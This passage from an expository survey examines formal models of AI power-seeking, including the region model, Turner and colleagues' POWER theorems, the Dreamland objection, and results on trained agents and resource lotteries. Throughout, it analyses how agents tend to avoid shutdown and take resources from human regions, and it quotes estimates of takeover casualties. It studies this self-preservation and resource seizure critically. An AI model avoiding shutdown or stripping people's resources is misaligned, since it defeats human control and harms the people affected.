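The theorems account for only part of this. At $w = 0$, Theorem 2 applies with $u = 2$ and $U(b) = 4$, so the agent must burn something in $h$. The agent actually burns everything in $h$, but the theorem doesn't imply that. For positive weights, the utility of $h$ can range from 0 to $4w$, so Theorem 3 requires $4 > 2 + 4w$, or $w < ½$. For $w$ between ½ and 1, the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent still burns the 0s. The proof assumes that taking energy from $h$ might leave $h$ in its worst state, but the agent can take the energy and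 keep the 1s.

When the weight on $h$ is above 1, the agent burns nothing there. It only puts energy in, so all its actions in $h$ are null, but it still changes every 0 in the region. If people live in $h$ and want it to stay 0101, a high weight helps them no more than a low one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude that the agent doesn't leave $h$ alone, whatever it values.

Which bits the agent burns depends on their current values as well as on the weights of their regions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has a 1 in a low-weight region, a 0 in a medium-weight region and a 0 in a high-weight region. It wants to set the high-weight 0 to 1, which takes one unit of energy. The best source is the medium-weight 0, even though the agent cares more about that region than about the low-weight one, because that 0 currently contributes nothing and burning it lets the agent keep the 1.

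The result also depends on the agent having a use for the energy. If $g$ had started as 1111, an agent indifferent to $h$ could already have everything it wanted without acting. The condition $U(b) > u$ would then fail, and leaving $h$ alone would be one of the agent's optimal plans. The general statement excludes this case by requiring the other regions to contain at least as many 0s as $h$ has bits. Under that requirement, an indifferent agent burns all of $h$, or all but one bit.

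### Thorstad's version of the model

Thorstad's 2024 paper contains the most detailed criticism of the region model. The 2026 paper omits the model, though a footnote mentions a longer version with arguments against it. Some of the criticism concerns a model that differs from the original in ways that affect the results.

In Thorstad's summary of the Bit Universe, a 0 is a bit the agent has already spent, and only 1s can serve as fuel. The two regions in the example contain two 1s in all, and the agent can never increase that number, because it has to burn a 1 for every 1 it creates. With $w$ below 1, it burns the two 1s in $h$ and creates two in $g$. With $w$ above 1, leaving $h$ at 0101 is optimal, so a high enough weight protects the region as it is. In the original, it doesn't, because the agent benefits from using the 0s either as fuel or as bits to set.

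Thorstad's statement of Theorem 2 also keeps the agent's plan for the other regions fixed when testing whether adding a cheap lunch in region $i$ would increase total utility. It never would, because the agent is indifferent to region $i$ and nothing changes elsewhere. In the original theorem, the plan for the other regions changes, since the cheap lunch is meant to provide resources for a better one.

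### Does indifference do all the work?

Thorstad's main objections do not depend on these details. One is that the first two theorems are unsurprising. An agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well, just as Thorstad cares little for coffee beans and grinds them. The argument that AI will seek power is supposed to cover many kinds of agents, including those that care about people, but these theorems cover only indifferent agents.

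"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" largely concedes that its result is unsurprising, saying that readers who find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. But not everyone found it obvious. Tipler claimed that abundance would keep indifferent machines away from humans, and the theorems show what is wrong with that claim. They give less support to the larger claim that most agents will have a strong incentive to take resources, since the paper never shows that most agents are indifferent or nearly so.

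Theorem 3 does apply to agents that care, but Thorstad finds nothing new in it. Under the theorem, an agent will draw resources from one place if they do enough good in another, and most people think this is sometimes right. The tradeoff would be threatening only if it were large enough to disempower humanity permanently. Philosophers have long discussed ways to block extreme tradeoffs, such as absolute limits on what one may do for the greater good, extra weight for those who are worse off, risk aversion and upper bounds on utility.

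Not all of these would help inside the model. Its outcomes are certain, so aversion to risk makes no difference. Its sets are finite, so every utility function already has an upper bound. Reaching that bound must not require region $i$'s tokens, or the bound doesn't protect the region. Absolute limits would work, but an agent that observes them is no longer a maximizer of total utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either avoiding such maximizers or giving the agent a goal with the right incentives for the regions where people live. On this point, they and Thorstad are closer than the objection suggests. Thorstad is right, however, that the theorems don't measure how much an agent would take from people.

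Thorstad also points out that the agent in the Bit Universe receives its weights from outside, presumably from its designers, who could give the human region a large weight. Resources would then flow into that region, which is "not obviously a bad thing". If this were not enough, designers could have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic. The agent could then discount the action's utility accordingly, or ignore the action if the probability fell below some threshold.

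The example with $w$ above 1 partly answers the question. Resources flow into $h$, but the agent uses them to turn it into 1111. The weight determines how much the region counts, but the utility function $U_h$ determines which of its states are good, so if $U_h$ is wrong, a higher weight makes the agent pursue the wrong thing harder. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a similar point about real systems, arguing that giving an AI some humanlike values is not the same as giving it all human values at a low weight. An AI with something like a drive for conservation, for example, might preserve humans in a form edited to its own taste.

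This answer goes beyond what the theorems show. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so the agent is unlikely to satisfy them. Thorstad correctly objects that nothing in the model supports this claim. The model includes $U_h$ but doesn't describe how designers would specify it or how often they would get it wrong.

### How much concern would be enough

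Theorem 3 identifies the comparison that people can disagree about, which is between the gain elsewhere, $U(b) - u$, and the agent's concern for a region, $\Delta u_i$. If the gain is larger, the agent is certain to take from the region. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad describes rapid swamping, a severe form of misalignment in which an agent values some goals so much that achieving them could outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. This is much the same comparison, with humanity's region as region $i$.

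Thorstad doubts that developers will build such agents. Most known cases of a system learning the wrong goal involve simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Language models understand much more about what people want. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise a terrible tradeoff, but weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do when it has the option. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that humane behaviour in training reveals little about how an AI will act once it has far more options.

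Others have debated whether even a tiny amount of concern might be enough. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reproduces an exchange between Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. Christiano argues that humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist. Because humans are the only example of a smart mind so far, he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

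The region model can represent Christiano's argument. Suppose that every additional token is worth the same to the agent, and that it would give up a trillionth of all its tokens for the sake of the people in region $h$. Its concern for $h$ is then worth at least as much to it as those tokens. If $h$ contains less than a trillionth of all the tokens there are, the agent cannot gain enough by stripping it, so the condition of Theorem 3 fails. Abundance elsewhere therefore matters a great deal when the agent has a little concern for $h$, because $h$'s tokens become a negligible part of what the agent could have, but it makes no difference when the agent is completely indifferent and still has a use for more.

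Soares grants that an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences "in precisely the right way" might well give them a good future. The disagreement is over how likely the AI is to do it in the right way. For example, it might satisfy people's preferences by granting every wish they make, in which case only the most careful people would end up alive and well. In the model's terms, Christiano argues that $\Delta u_h$ is probably not too small, and Soares replies that the states of $h$ that the agent ranks highest are probably not the ones the people in $h$ would choose.

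## Power as the average value of a position over many goals

The region model has explicit resources but takes one utility function at a time, so it can't show how many goals would lead an agent to want those resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) covers many goals at once but has no variable for a resource. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and its measure, POWER, is how well an agent in a given state could do on average across those goals. On this view, money gives people power because it helps with most things they might want, and a person in physical restraints has little power because they can't achieve most goals.

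### Building the formula

The model starts from an MDP without rewards. A reward function $R$ assigns a number $R(s)$ to each state $s$, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends in that state. Each reward function represents one possible final goal.

For a given $R$, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ measures how well an agent starting in $s$ can do by that one goal. To cover many goals, Turner and colleagues draw $R$ from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and take the average:

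$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

This average includes $R(s)$, the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer do anything about. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract it. The average also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent adds up rewards over an ever longer future. A reward of 1 at every later step would be worth

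$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

and dividing by this amount keeps the measure finite. The result is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

POWER is thus an average reward per step, counted from the next step on, with earlier steps weighted more than later ones. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. It can't exceed the average, over $\mathcal{D}$, of the highest reward that any state offers. A state's POWER equals this bound if the agent can get from that state to every state in one step and can stay wherever it goes.

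An action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads to states whose expected POWER is at least as high. "Seeks" describes only where the action leads, so the agent need not want power or have any concept of it.

### Three positions

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end stays there whatever it does, so it collects the same reward at every step. That reward is ½ on average, which is the dead end's POWER.

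Now suppose that the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there. It will settle in whichever has the higher reward. The expected highest of $n$ draws is $n/(n+1)$, so with two states POWER is ⅔. The agent could also alternate between them, but that is never better than settling in the better one.

The calculation changes if the agent can't stay in the other state and has to come straight back. Let $x$ be the reward of the state it starts in and $y$ the reward of the other. If $y$ is higher, the agent does best to alternate, so its rewards from the next step on are $y, x, y, x$ and so on. If $x$ is higher, it stays and collects $x$ every time. A single expression for the weighted average covers both cases:

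$$\frac{\max(x,y)+\gamma x}{1+\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{POWER}=\frac{\tfrac23+\tfrac12\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

| What the agent can do | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only stay | ½ | 0.50 |
| Stay, or visit another state every other step | (⅔ + ½γ)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Stay, or move to another state for good | ⅔ | 0.67 |

For an agent that cares almost only about the next step, a state it can visit is worth as much as one it can stay in, and POWER is close to ⅔ in both cases. For a very patient agent, the POWER of the alternating position falls to about 0.58.

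Patience also brings the POWER of two states closer together when the agent can easily move between them. If it can get from either state to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. A patient agent therefore loses very little POWER by taking a step it can easily undo. Large differences come from changes that are slow, risky or impossible to reverse.

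### What "most" goals means

These numbers depend on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains a single reward function that rewards only being in the dead end, the dead end has more POWER than any state from which the agent can't reach it. To keep their results from depending on a choice of $\mathcal{D}$, Turner and colleagues compare each distribution with all its variants, obtained by permuting which states receive which rewards. A distribution and its variants form an orbit. A single reward function counts as a distribution, so it also has an orbit.

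For example, suppose an agent can finish in a dead end or in either of two states in a room, and these three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Each of the six possible orders is a different goal. The dead end has the highest reward under two of these goals, and a state in the room has the highest reward under the other four.

Turner and colleagues write that one quantity is at least as large as another for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, the first quantity is larger for at least as many members as it is smaller. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", since an even split is enough. Some of their results have a strict version, but even that guarantees a majority in at least one orbit, not necessarily in all of them.

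The definition also gives every member of an orbit the same weight. The paper notes that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, so a count of goals isn't a probability. Permuting the states doesn't change a distribution that treats them all alike, such as the independent uniform draws above, so that distribution is the only member of its orbit. For such a distribution, a claim about "most" is an ordinary comparison of two numbers, such as ½ and ⅔.

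### Copies of options

The three positions come from one small environment in the paper. An agent stands at a junction with exits to shutdown, which is a dead end, and to a left room and a right room. It can't return to the junction from either room. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state. The agent can stay in the lower or upper state of the right room, but only in the lower state of the left room, because there it has to return to the lower state after each visit to the upper one.

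Turner and colleagues compare such places by listing the agent's options at each one. An option is a visit distribution, which records how often the agent will be in each state if it follows a given policy, with later visits discounted. To find the value of a policy, multiply each state's reward by the visits to it and add up the results. The list of visit distributions is therefore enough to work out what a position is worth for any goal.

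One state has at least as many options as another if its list of options contains a copy of the other's list. A copy is the same list with some pairs of states swapped. From the lower left state, the agent can stay or alternate. Swapping the left room's states with the right room's turns these options into staying or alternating in the right room, and the agent can do both from the lower right state. From there it can also move to the upper state and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left.

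The swap also provides the proof. Take any distribution for which the lower left state has more POWER than the lower right one, and swap the rewards of the two rooms. The lower right state now has more POWER. Two different distributions are still different after the swap, so in every orbit the members that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right. The main results all depend on arguments like this:

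| Result | Condition | Conclusion | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | One state's options contain a copy of another's | The state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions | Any |
| Proposition 6.9, on POWER | The options after action $a$ contain a copy of those after $a'$, and the agent can't return to its present state after $a'$ | $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions | Any |
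| Proposition 6.9, on optimality | The options after $a$ contain a copy of those after $a'$, and the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of these actions now | $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most distributions | Any |
| Theorem 6.13 | One set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and the other patterns that could be best share no states with either set | The agent is at least as likely to do best by ending up in the larger set, for most distributions | Only long-run average reward counts |
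| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can settle for good in at least two different states | The agent tends not to end up in any particular one of them | Only long-run average reward counts |

For Proposition 6.6, the copy can leave out dominated options, meaning options that are never strictly the best for any goal.

Proposition 6.9 suggests, for instance, that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase straight away, since it can break it later but can't unbreak it. The symmetries the proposition needs are, by the paper's own account, hard to satisfy. The two sides have to match exactly at every step, so one extra corridor on one side could break the symmetry.

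The last two results have weaker requirements because they concern agents that maximize average reward over an endless future. For these agents, only the share of time spent in each state in the long run matters, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. A terminal state, which the agent can't leave, gives only one such distribution. If the agent could settle in some other state instead, Corollary 6.14 applies, and the agent tends to avoid the terminal state. Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid it.

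The corollary applies to where an agent stays, not to the places it passes through on the way. For example, a robot that could idle anywhere in a room will tend not to idle forever in the exact center, but it may well cross the center.

When rewards are independent and uniform, an agent at the junction that maximizes average reward does best in the right room for about 47% of reward functions, in the left room for 29% and by shutting down for 24%. The right room is best for more reward functions than either alternative, but for fewer than half of them overall. The authors also warn that their claims about "most" distributions hold for pairs and can't simply be chained together.

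None of these results mentions resources. That patient agents will also tend to accumulate them is something the authors only conjecture.

### When more POWER is a detour

An action that seeks more POWER can be optimal for fewer goals, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. An agent can go north or north-east. From the northern state it can reach three final outcomes, and from the north-eastern state only two of those three. If the agent is very patient and rewards are uniformly distributed, the northern state has a POWER of ¾ and the north-eastern state ⅔. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and going north-east for the other two thirds. The agent has to go north only when the extra outcome is the best of the three, because otherwise north is a longer route to an outcome it could reach by going north-east.

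POWER is an average, so it depends on how much better or worse a position is for each goal, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best action. An action can be slightly better than another for most goals and much worse for the rest, so the two measures can disagree. In Thorstad's terms, POWER measures Goal Realization, and the probability that an action is optimal is closer to Goal Pursuit.

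At a "fork in the road", two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to seek more POWER and to be optimal. Such forks are thought to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

### Counting reachable states instead

Empowerment is an older, information-theoretic alternative to POWER. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes $n$ steps later, which is roughly how much the agent's actions can determine what it sees. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in $n$ steps.

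Turner and colleagues object that measuring empowerment requires choosing $n$, the number of steps. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. In another, an agent passes through one of several black states and later arrives at one of several red states. It can choose the black and red states independently from the first starting point, but not from the second. The agent can reach the same number of states at each step from either starting point, so empowerment is the same. But if the leftmost black state and the rightmost red state each carry a reward, the agent can collect both only from the first starting point. The first starting point has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions, because its options contain a copy of the second's.

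The paper acknowledges that empowerment could be repaired by looking at whole sequences of states. The example shows that the phrase "keeping options open" can mislead if it refers only to the number of places an agent can reach, since two agents with the same destinations may differ in what they can combine on the way.

### Options that the agent doesn't know about

POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can give odd results. Some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that someone buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows.

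In one example, an agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, half of which take it left and half right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one outcome, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. If rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent is patient, the right has more POWER (¾) than the left (⅔). But an agent that experiments at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions on the right. It is better off on the left, where it can find both outcomes and get ⅔ on average, than on the right, where it knows only one outcome and gets ½.

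In this version, an agent at the starting point has a POWER of ½ if it acts at random, ¾ once it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and ⅚ once it knows how to reach all five. The world stays the same, so the increase comes only from learning. This version of POWER can at least reflect such a gain, whereas the region model's agent was omniscient and had nothing to gain from learning or more computing power.

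### What counts as a separate state

All these comparisons depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. The can-collecting robot's MDP, for example, has only two states, high and low charge. Suppose each has a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.9. With a low charge, the robot can stay there by waiting or switch to a high charge by recharging, so its POWER is ⅔. With a high charge, it can also stay there by waiting, but it can switch to a low charge only by searching, which runs the battery down half the time, so its POWER is about 0.65.

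By this measure, a nearly empty battery is slightly better than a full one. Half of the goals counted assign more value to a low charge in itself, and none can assign value to soda cans, because the states don't include them. To represent charge as useful, the modeller has to add states for the outcomes that charge lets the robot bring about.

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies on contact with a ghost. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately. In their version, death leads to a "game over" state that displays the final screen, so each final screen is a separate ending. Dying immediately leads to just one of these endings, so an agent may survive only to die later on a screen that gives more reward. If the modeller merged all the final screens into one, survival would keep many fewer outcomes open.

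Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence, using a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state at the junction with a large network of states, each within one step of every other. Once the agent enters the network, it can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room, so Proposition 6.9 implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at any discount factor.

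The effect is large even for a small Dreamland. With independent uniform rewards and an agent that maximizes its long-run average, the percentages of reward functions that favour each exit are:

| States beyond the harmless exit | Harmless exit | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| 10 | 76% | 8% | 15% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Nothing in the rooms has changed, and a human observer might see no difference between the ten-state version and shutdown.

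Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then people can solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, because such an agent might also treat a single state as many.

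There is a case for accepting the prediction but denying that it offers an easy solution. Dreamland has to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. This is easy when matching two small rooms, but the world outside a computer has far more possible states than the computer. An agent that stays outside could also count sheep there. If that is treated as a set of separate options, the outside contains a copy of Dreamland and much more, so the agent has more options outside, which again favours staying out. But this reply relies on another judgement about which states to count.

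The other reply is to count only goals that depend on certain features of the world. If no feature distinguishes one Dreamland state from another, Dreamland is a single outcome, however many states it has. This seems the better repair, but it requires the modeller to decide which features the agent might care about before proving anything, and orbits were meant to avoid assumptions about what the agent wants. The theorems are therefore still mathematically valid, but Dreamland undermines the step from "the model represents shutdown as one state" to "most goals disfavour shutdown".

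Thorstad raises a further objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the states. An agent whose rewards favour shutdown will shut down, even if most permutations of its rewards would favour something else. The count of those permutations is informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making a crime any more likely.

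Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the goals of real systems aren't arbitrary members of an orbit. But they add that it may still be hard to find a member that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad replies that the claim that this is hard needs a separate argument. That seems right, since the theorems don't model how designers choose reward functions.

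### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument still holds if they are retargetable. A procedure that takes some setting as input, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$, is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some permutation turns every setting for which it favours $A$ into one for which it favours $B$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. This replaces the earlier bound of "at least half" with a ratio.

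A procedure that picks outcomes at random is trivially retargetable to the larger set, because it already favours that set under every setting. A procedure that makes the same choice under every setting isn't retargetable.

The result of the counting argument also depends on what the settings apply to. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that all of them except climbing down a ladder are fatal. A procedure that chooses by rewards attached to the moves themselves will pick a fatal move for most settings, by four to one. But an agent that optimizes rewards attached to later outcomes will climb down for most settings, because nearly all the outcomes are reached by climbing down.

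Turner and Tadepalli consider whether a learning algorithm will produce an agent that leaves the game's first room. The reward depends on the items the agent holds at the end, which restricts the goals to a few features. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay in the first room. If the two values are swapped, training produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for video games, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the items' values cannot retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that the tendency to seek power will therefore grow with capability.

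Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the concern that training shapes an agent's goals. They consider the set of reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behavior equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

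Training does not constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so permuting those rewards gives another goal that fits the training just as well. Suppose that in a new situation, the agent can either shut down or go on to any of $n$ states that it can revisit indefinitely. If shutdown is optimal for some goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than each of the $n$ others. Swapping its reward with that of each other state in turn produces $n$ different goals for which avoiding shutdown is optimal. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit its training, or nine in ten if $n$ is 9.

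The proof requires a patient agent, nonnegative rewards and a new situation from which the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas the terminal state in Turner and colleagues' model gives a reward at every step. The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from all those that fit. Learning algorithms favour some solutions over others, and if they favour goals that treat new situations much like familiar ones, the fraction $n/(n+1)$ is a poor predictor of what the agent will do. Dreamland also applies here, because the result compares a single shutdown state with many alternatives. Krakovna and Kramar list most of their assumptions and call for work on how likely these are to hold.

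### Later views of the results

At first, Turner (2022) suggested in a doctoral dissertation that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction after deployment, since most agent goals conflict with people's. Turner and Tadepalli are more careful in their joint paper, admitting in a footnote that they speak loosely when they treat reward functions as descriptions of a trained agent's goals. Reward changes a network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward in new situations.

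Turner has since said that the original paper made a serious mistake by confusing reward with an agent's goal, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI alignment. Turner also considers it unrealistic to assume that if people might specify a goal, they might also specify every permutation of it, which is close to Thorstad's objection. These criticisms don't affect the proofs, which Turner still finds beautiful.

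Other writers still rely on the theorems, sometimes with the same caution. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as proven for optimal policies under the symmetry assumptions, but adds that "tends to" describes a pattern across possible goals rather than any particular agent.

The measure has changed little. Tarsney defines power in terms of decision theory instead of MDPs and acknowledges close parallels with Turner and colleagues' definition. Tarsney's definition does not rank every pair of options. Proposition 6.6 likewise does not rank every pair of states, because each may offer something the other can't match. POWER still assigns a number to each state once someone has chosen a distribution over goals, but a different distribution may reverse their order.

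## When holding more of a resource means having more options

Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results on shutdown to conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to seek power "by accumulating resources", to the detriment of any other agents around. They say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking POWER would disempower others.

Thorstad pointed out in 2024 that the conjecture comes "without extended argument", and repeated the complaint in a 2026 paper. One possible argument is that more resources would let an agent do more things, and taking them from people would keep people from interfering with its plans. Thorstad replies that wanting to keep options open doesn't commit an agent to taking people's resources. People like to have options too, but that doesn't mean they would cause a catastrophe to keep them.

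Even when no other people are involved, the argument is also missing a step. The theorems compare sets of options, so applying them to resources requires showing that an agent with more of a resource has more options. Money is a convenient test case because a budget is easy to represent in an MDP.

### A budget in an MDP

Suppose an agent is in a shop with some coins. It has to buy one item at the next step and then keeps that item forever, so each item leads to a permanent outcome. The reward for each outcome is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent that can afford $m$ items buys the one with the highest reward and collects that reward at every later step. Its POWER is therefore the expected highest of $m$ draws:

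$$\text{POWER}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(R_1,\dots,R_m)\right]=\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

Patience makes no difference here, because the reward is the same at every later step. With some made-up prices, the result is:

| Coins | Items the agent can afford | POWER | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2/3 | |
| 50 | 5 | 5/6 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 5 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 20/21 | 0.12 |

Three more items add 0.17 to the agent's POWER, but the next fifteen add only 0.12. In general, one more item adds $1/((m+1)(m+2))$. The ten coins between 50 and 60 add nothing because they don't pay for anything new. If the shop has only 20 items, money beyond 200 coins also adds nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that power in this sense isn't simply the number of resources an agent has.

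Extra money doesn't help every agent. Being able to buy 20 items instead of 5 helps only if the agent's favourite of the 20 is one of the 15 new ones, which is true for 75% of goals. Going from 20 items to 21 helps for fewer than 5% of goals.

The agent also loses POWER as soon as it buys something, moving from a state where POWER is 20/21 to a dead end where it is ½. It buys anyway because POWER is an average over all goals, whereas the agent has only one goal and has found the best outcome for it. This agent has reason to accumulate money only in order to spend it. An optimal agent would keep accumulating only if the modeller added more things worth saving for.

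### A house and nine coins

The shop example assumes that an agent with 200 coins can bring about everything that an agent with 50 coins can. This doesn't follow from the definition of an MDP, because a state may include how many coins are left, in which case the same purchase leaves the two agents in different states.

Suppose a house costs one coin. An agent either buys it or doesn't, and nothing changes after that. A poor agent with one coin can end up with a house and no coins, or with no house and one coin. A rich agent with ten coins can end up with a house and nine coins, or with no house and ten coins. The two agents have no outcome in common. How their POWER compares depends on what the modeller assumes about leftover coins:

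| Assumption | Poor agent | Rich agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't throw coins away | 2 outcomes, POWER 2/3 | 2 outcomes, POWER 2/3 |
| The agent can throw coins away | 3 outcomes, POWER 3/4 | 21 outcomes, POWER 21/22 |
| No goal depends on leftover coins | 2 outcomes, POWER 2/3 | 2 outcomes, POWER 2/3 |

Under the first assumption, the rich agent has no more POWER than the poor one. The rich agent's options contain a copy of the poor agent's, in Turner and colleagues' sense, because a permutation can swap "house and no coins" with "house and nine coins". But the poor agent's options also contain a copy of the rich agent's. Containing a copy is enough to support a claim about most goals, but it doesn't let the rich agent do what the poor one can, so an agent that wants a house and no coins is better off poor.

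Under the second assumption, free disposal, the rich agent can do everything the poor agent can. It can finish with a house and zero to nine coins, or without a house and with zero to ten. However, most of its additional POWER comes from treating each number of leftover coins as a different thing to want, which multiplies the outcomes in the same way as in Dreamland.

The shop example relies on the third assumption, which matches the region model, where leftover tokens add nothing to the agent's utility. Under this assumption, the rich agent has all the poor agent's options without having to throw any money away. It has no additional options, because there is only one thing to buy. The assumption excludes misers, monks and anyone else with a goal about money itself. The claim that more money means more options therefore depends either on free disposal or on a decision about which goals to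 count.

### Larger sets of lotteries

Money often improves an agent's chance of getting a result without guaranteeing it. Tarsney covers such cases with decision trees, in which a series of choices and chance events leads to a final outcome. Each strategy for the rest of the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. Tarsney measures an agent's power at a given position by the set of lotteries available to it, including those it can get by choosing between strategies at random.

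The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely a function is, every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability, and the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero. Tarsney asks how likely the agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions, assuming it picks at random if both are equally good for it.

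For example, suppose exactly one of three projects will succeed: a bridge, a cure or a cathedral. An agent with little money can give any one of them a 40% chance, leaving 30% for each of the others. With more money, it can raise that chance to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. One can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the three certain outcomes. The poor agent's lotteries form a small triangle in the middle, and the rich agent's form a larger one that contains it.

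Tarsney defines four ways in which one set of lotteries can be larger than another:

| Relation | What the larger set contains | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The smaller set and more | More than 50%, but not certain (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | The smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | 100% (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the smaller set with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least 50% (Proposition 3) |
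| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | More than 50%, but not certain (Proposition 4) |

The three projects are a case of interiority. Whichever lottery the poor agent likes best, the rich agent can shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so every agent with a preference gains. An agent that cares only about the bridge goes from a 40% chance of success to 60%. It would accept up to a one-in-three risk of its worst outcome in exchange for the money. An agent that is equally happy with the bridge or the cure goes from 70% to 80%, and would accept a risk of up to one in eight.

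If the money helped only with the bridge, this would be a case of inclusion. An agent that wants only the cure would neither gain nor lose from having the money. The proof of Proposition 1 shows that there are always some goals for which the additional lotteries are better. Agents with other goals are indifferent and choose at random, so these goals make the option with the additional lotteries the more likely choice overall.

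The shop is also a case of inclusion. An agent with 50 coins can already make any of five outcomes certain, and more coins cannot raise those probabilities further. Its set of lotteries therefore reaches the edge of what is possible, so no larger set can surround it. Interiority fails if a poor agent can guarantee a single outcome, even if money would help with everything else.

Tarsney compares interiority, not mere inclusion, to gaining more of an all-purpose resource, but considers this comparison weaker than similar ones for survival and information. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, and an agent with free information can ignore it. The comparison for resources requires more idealization because a resource would have to help with every possible end. Tarsney also notes that most real choices close off some possibilities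 while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly.

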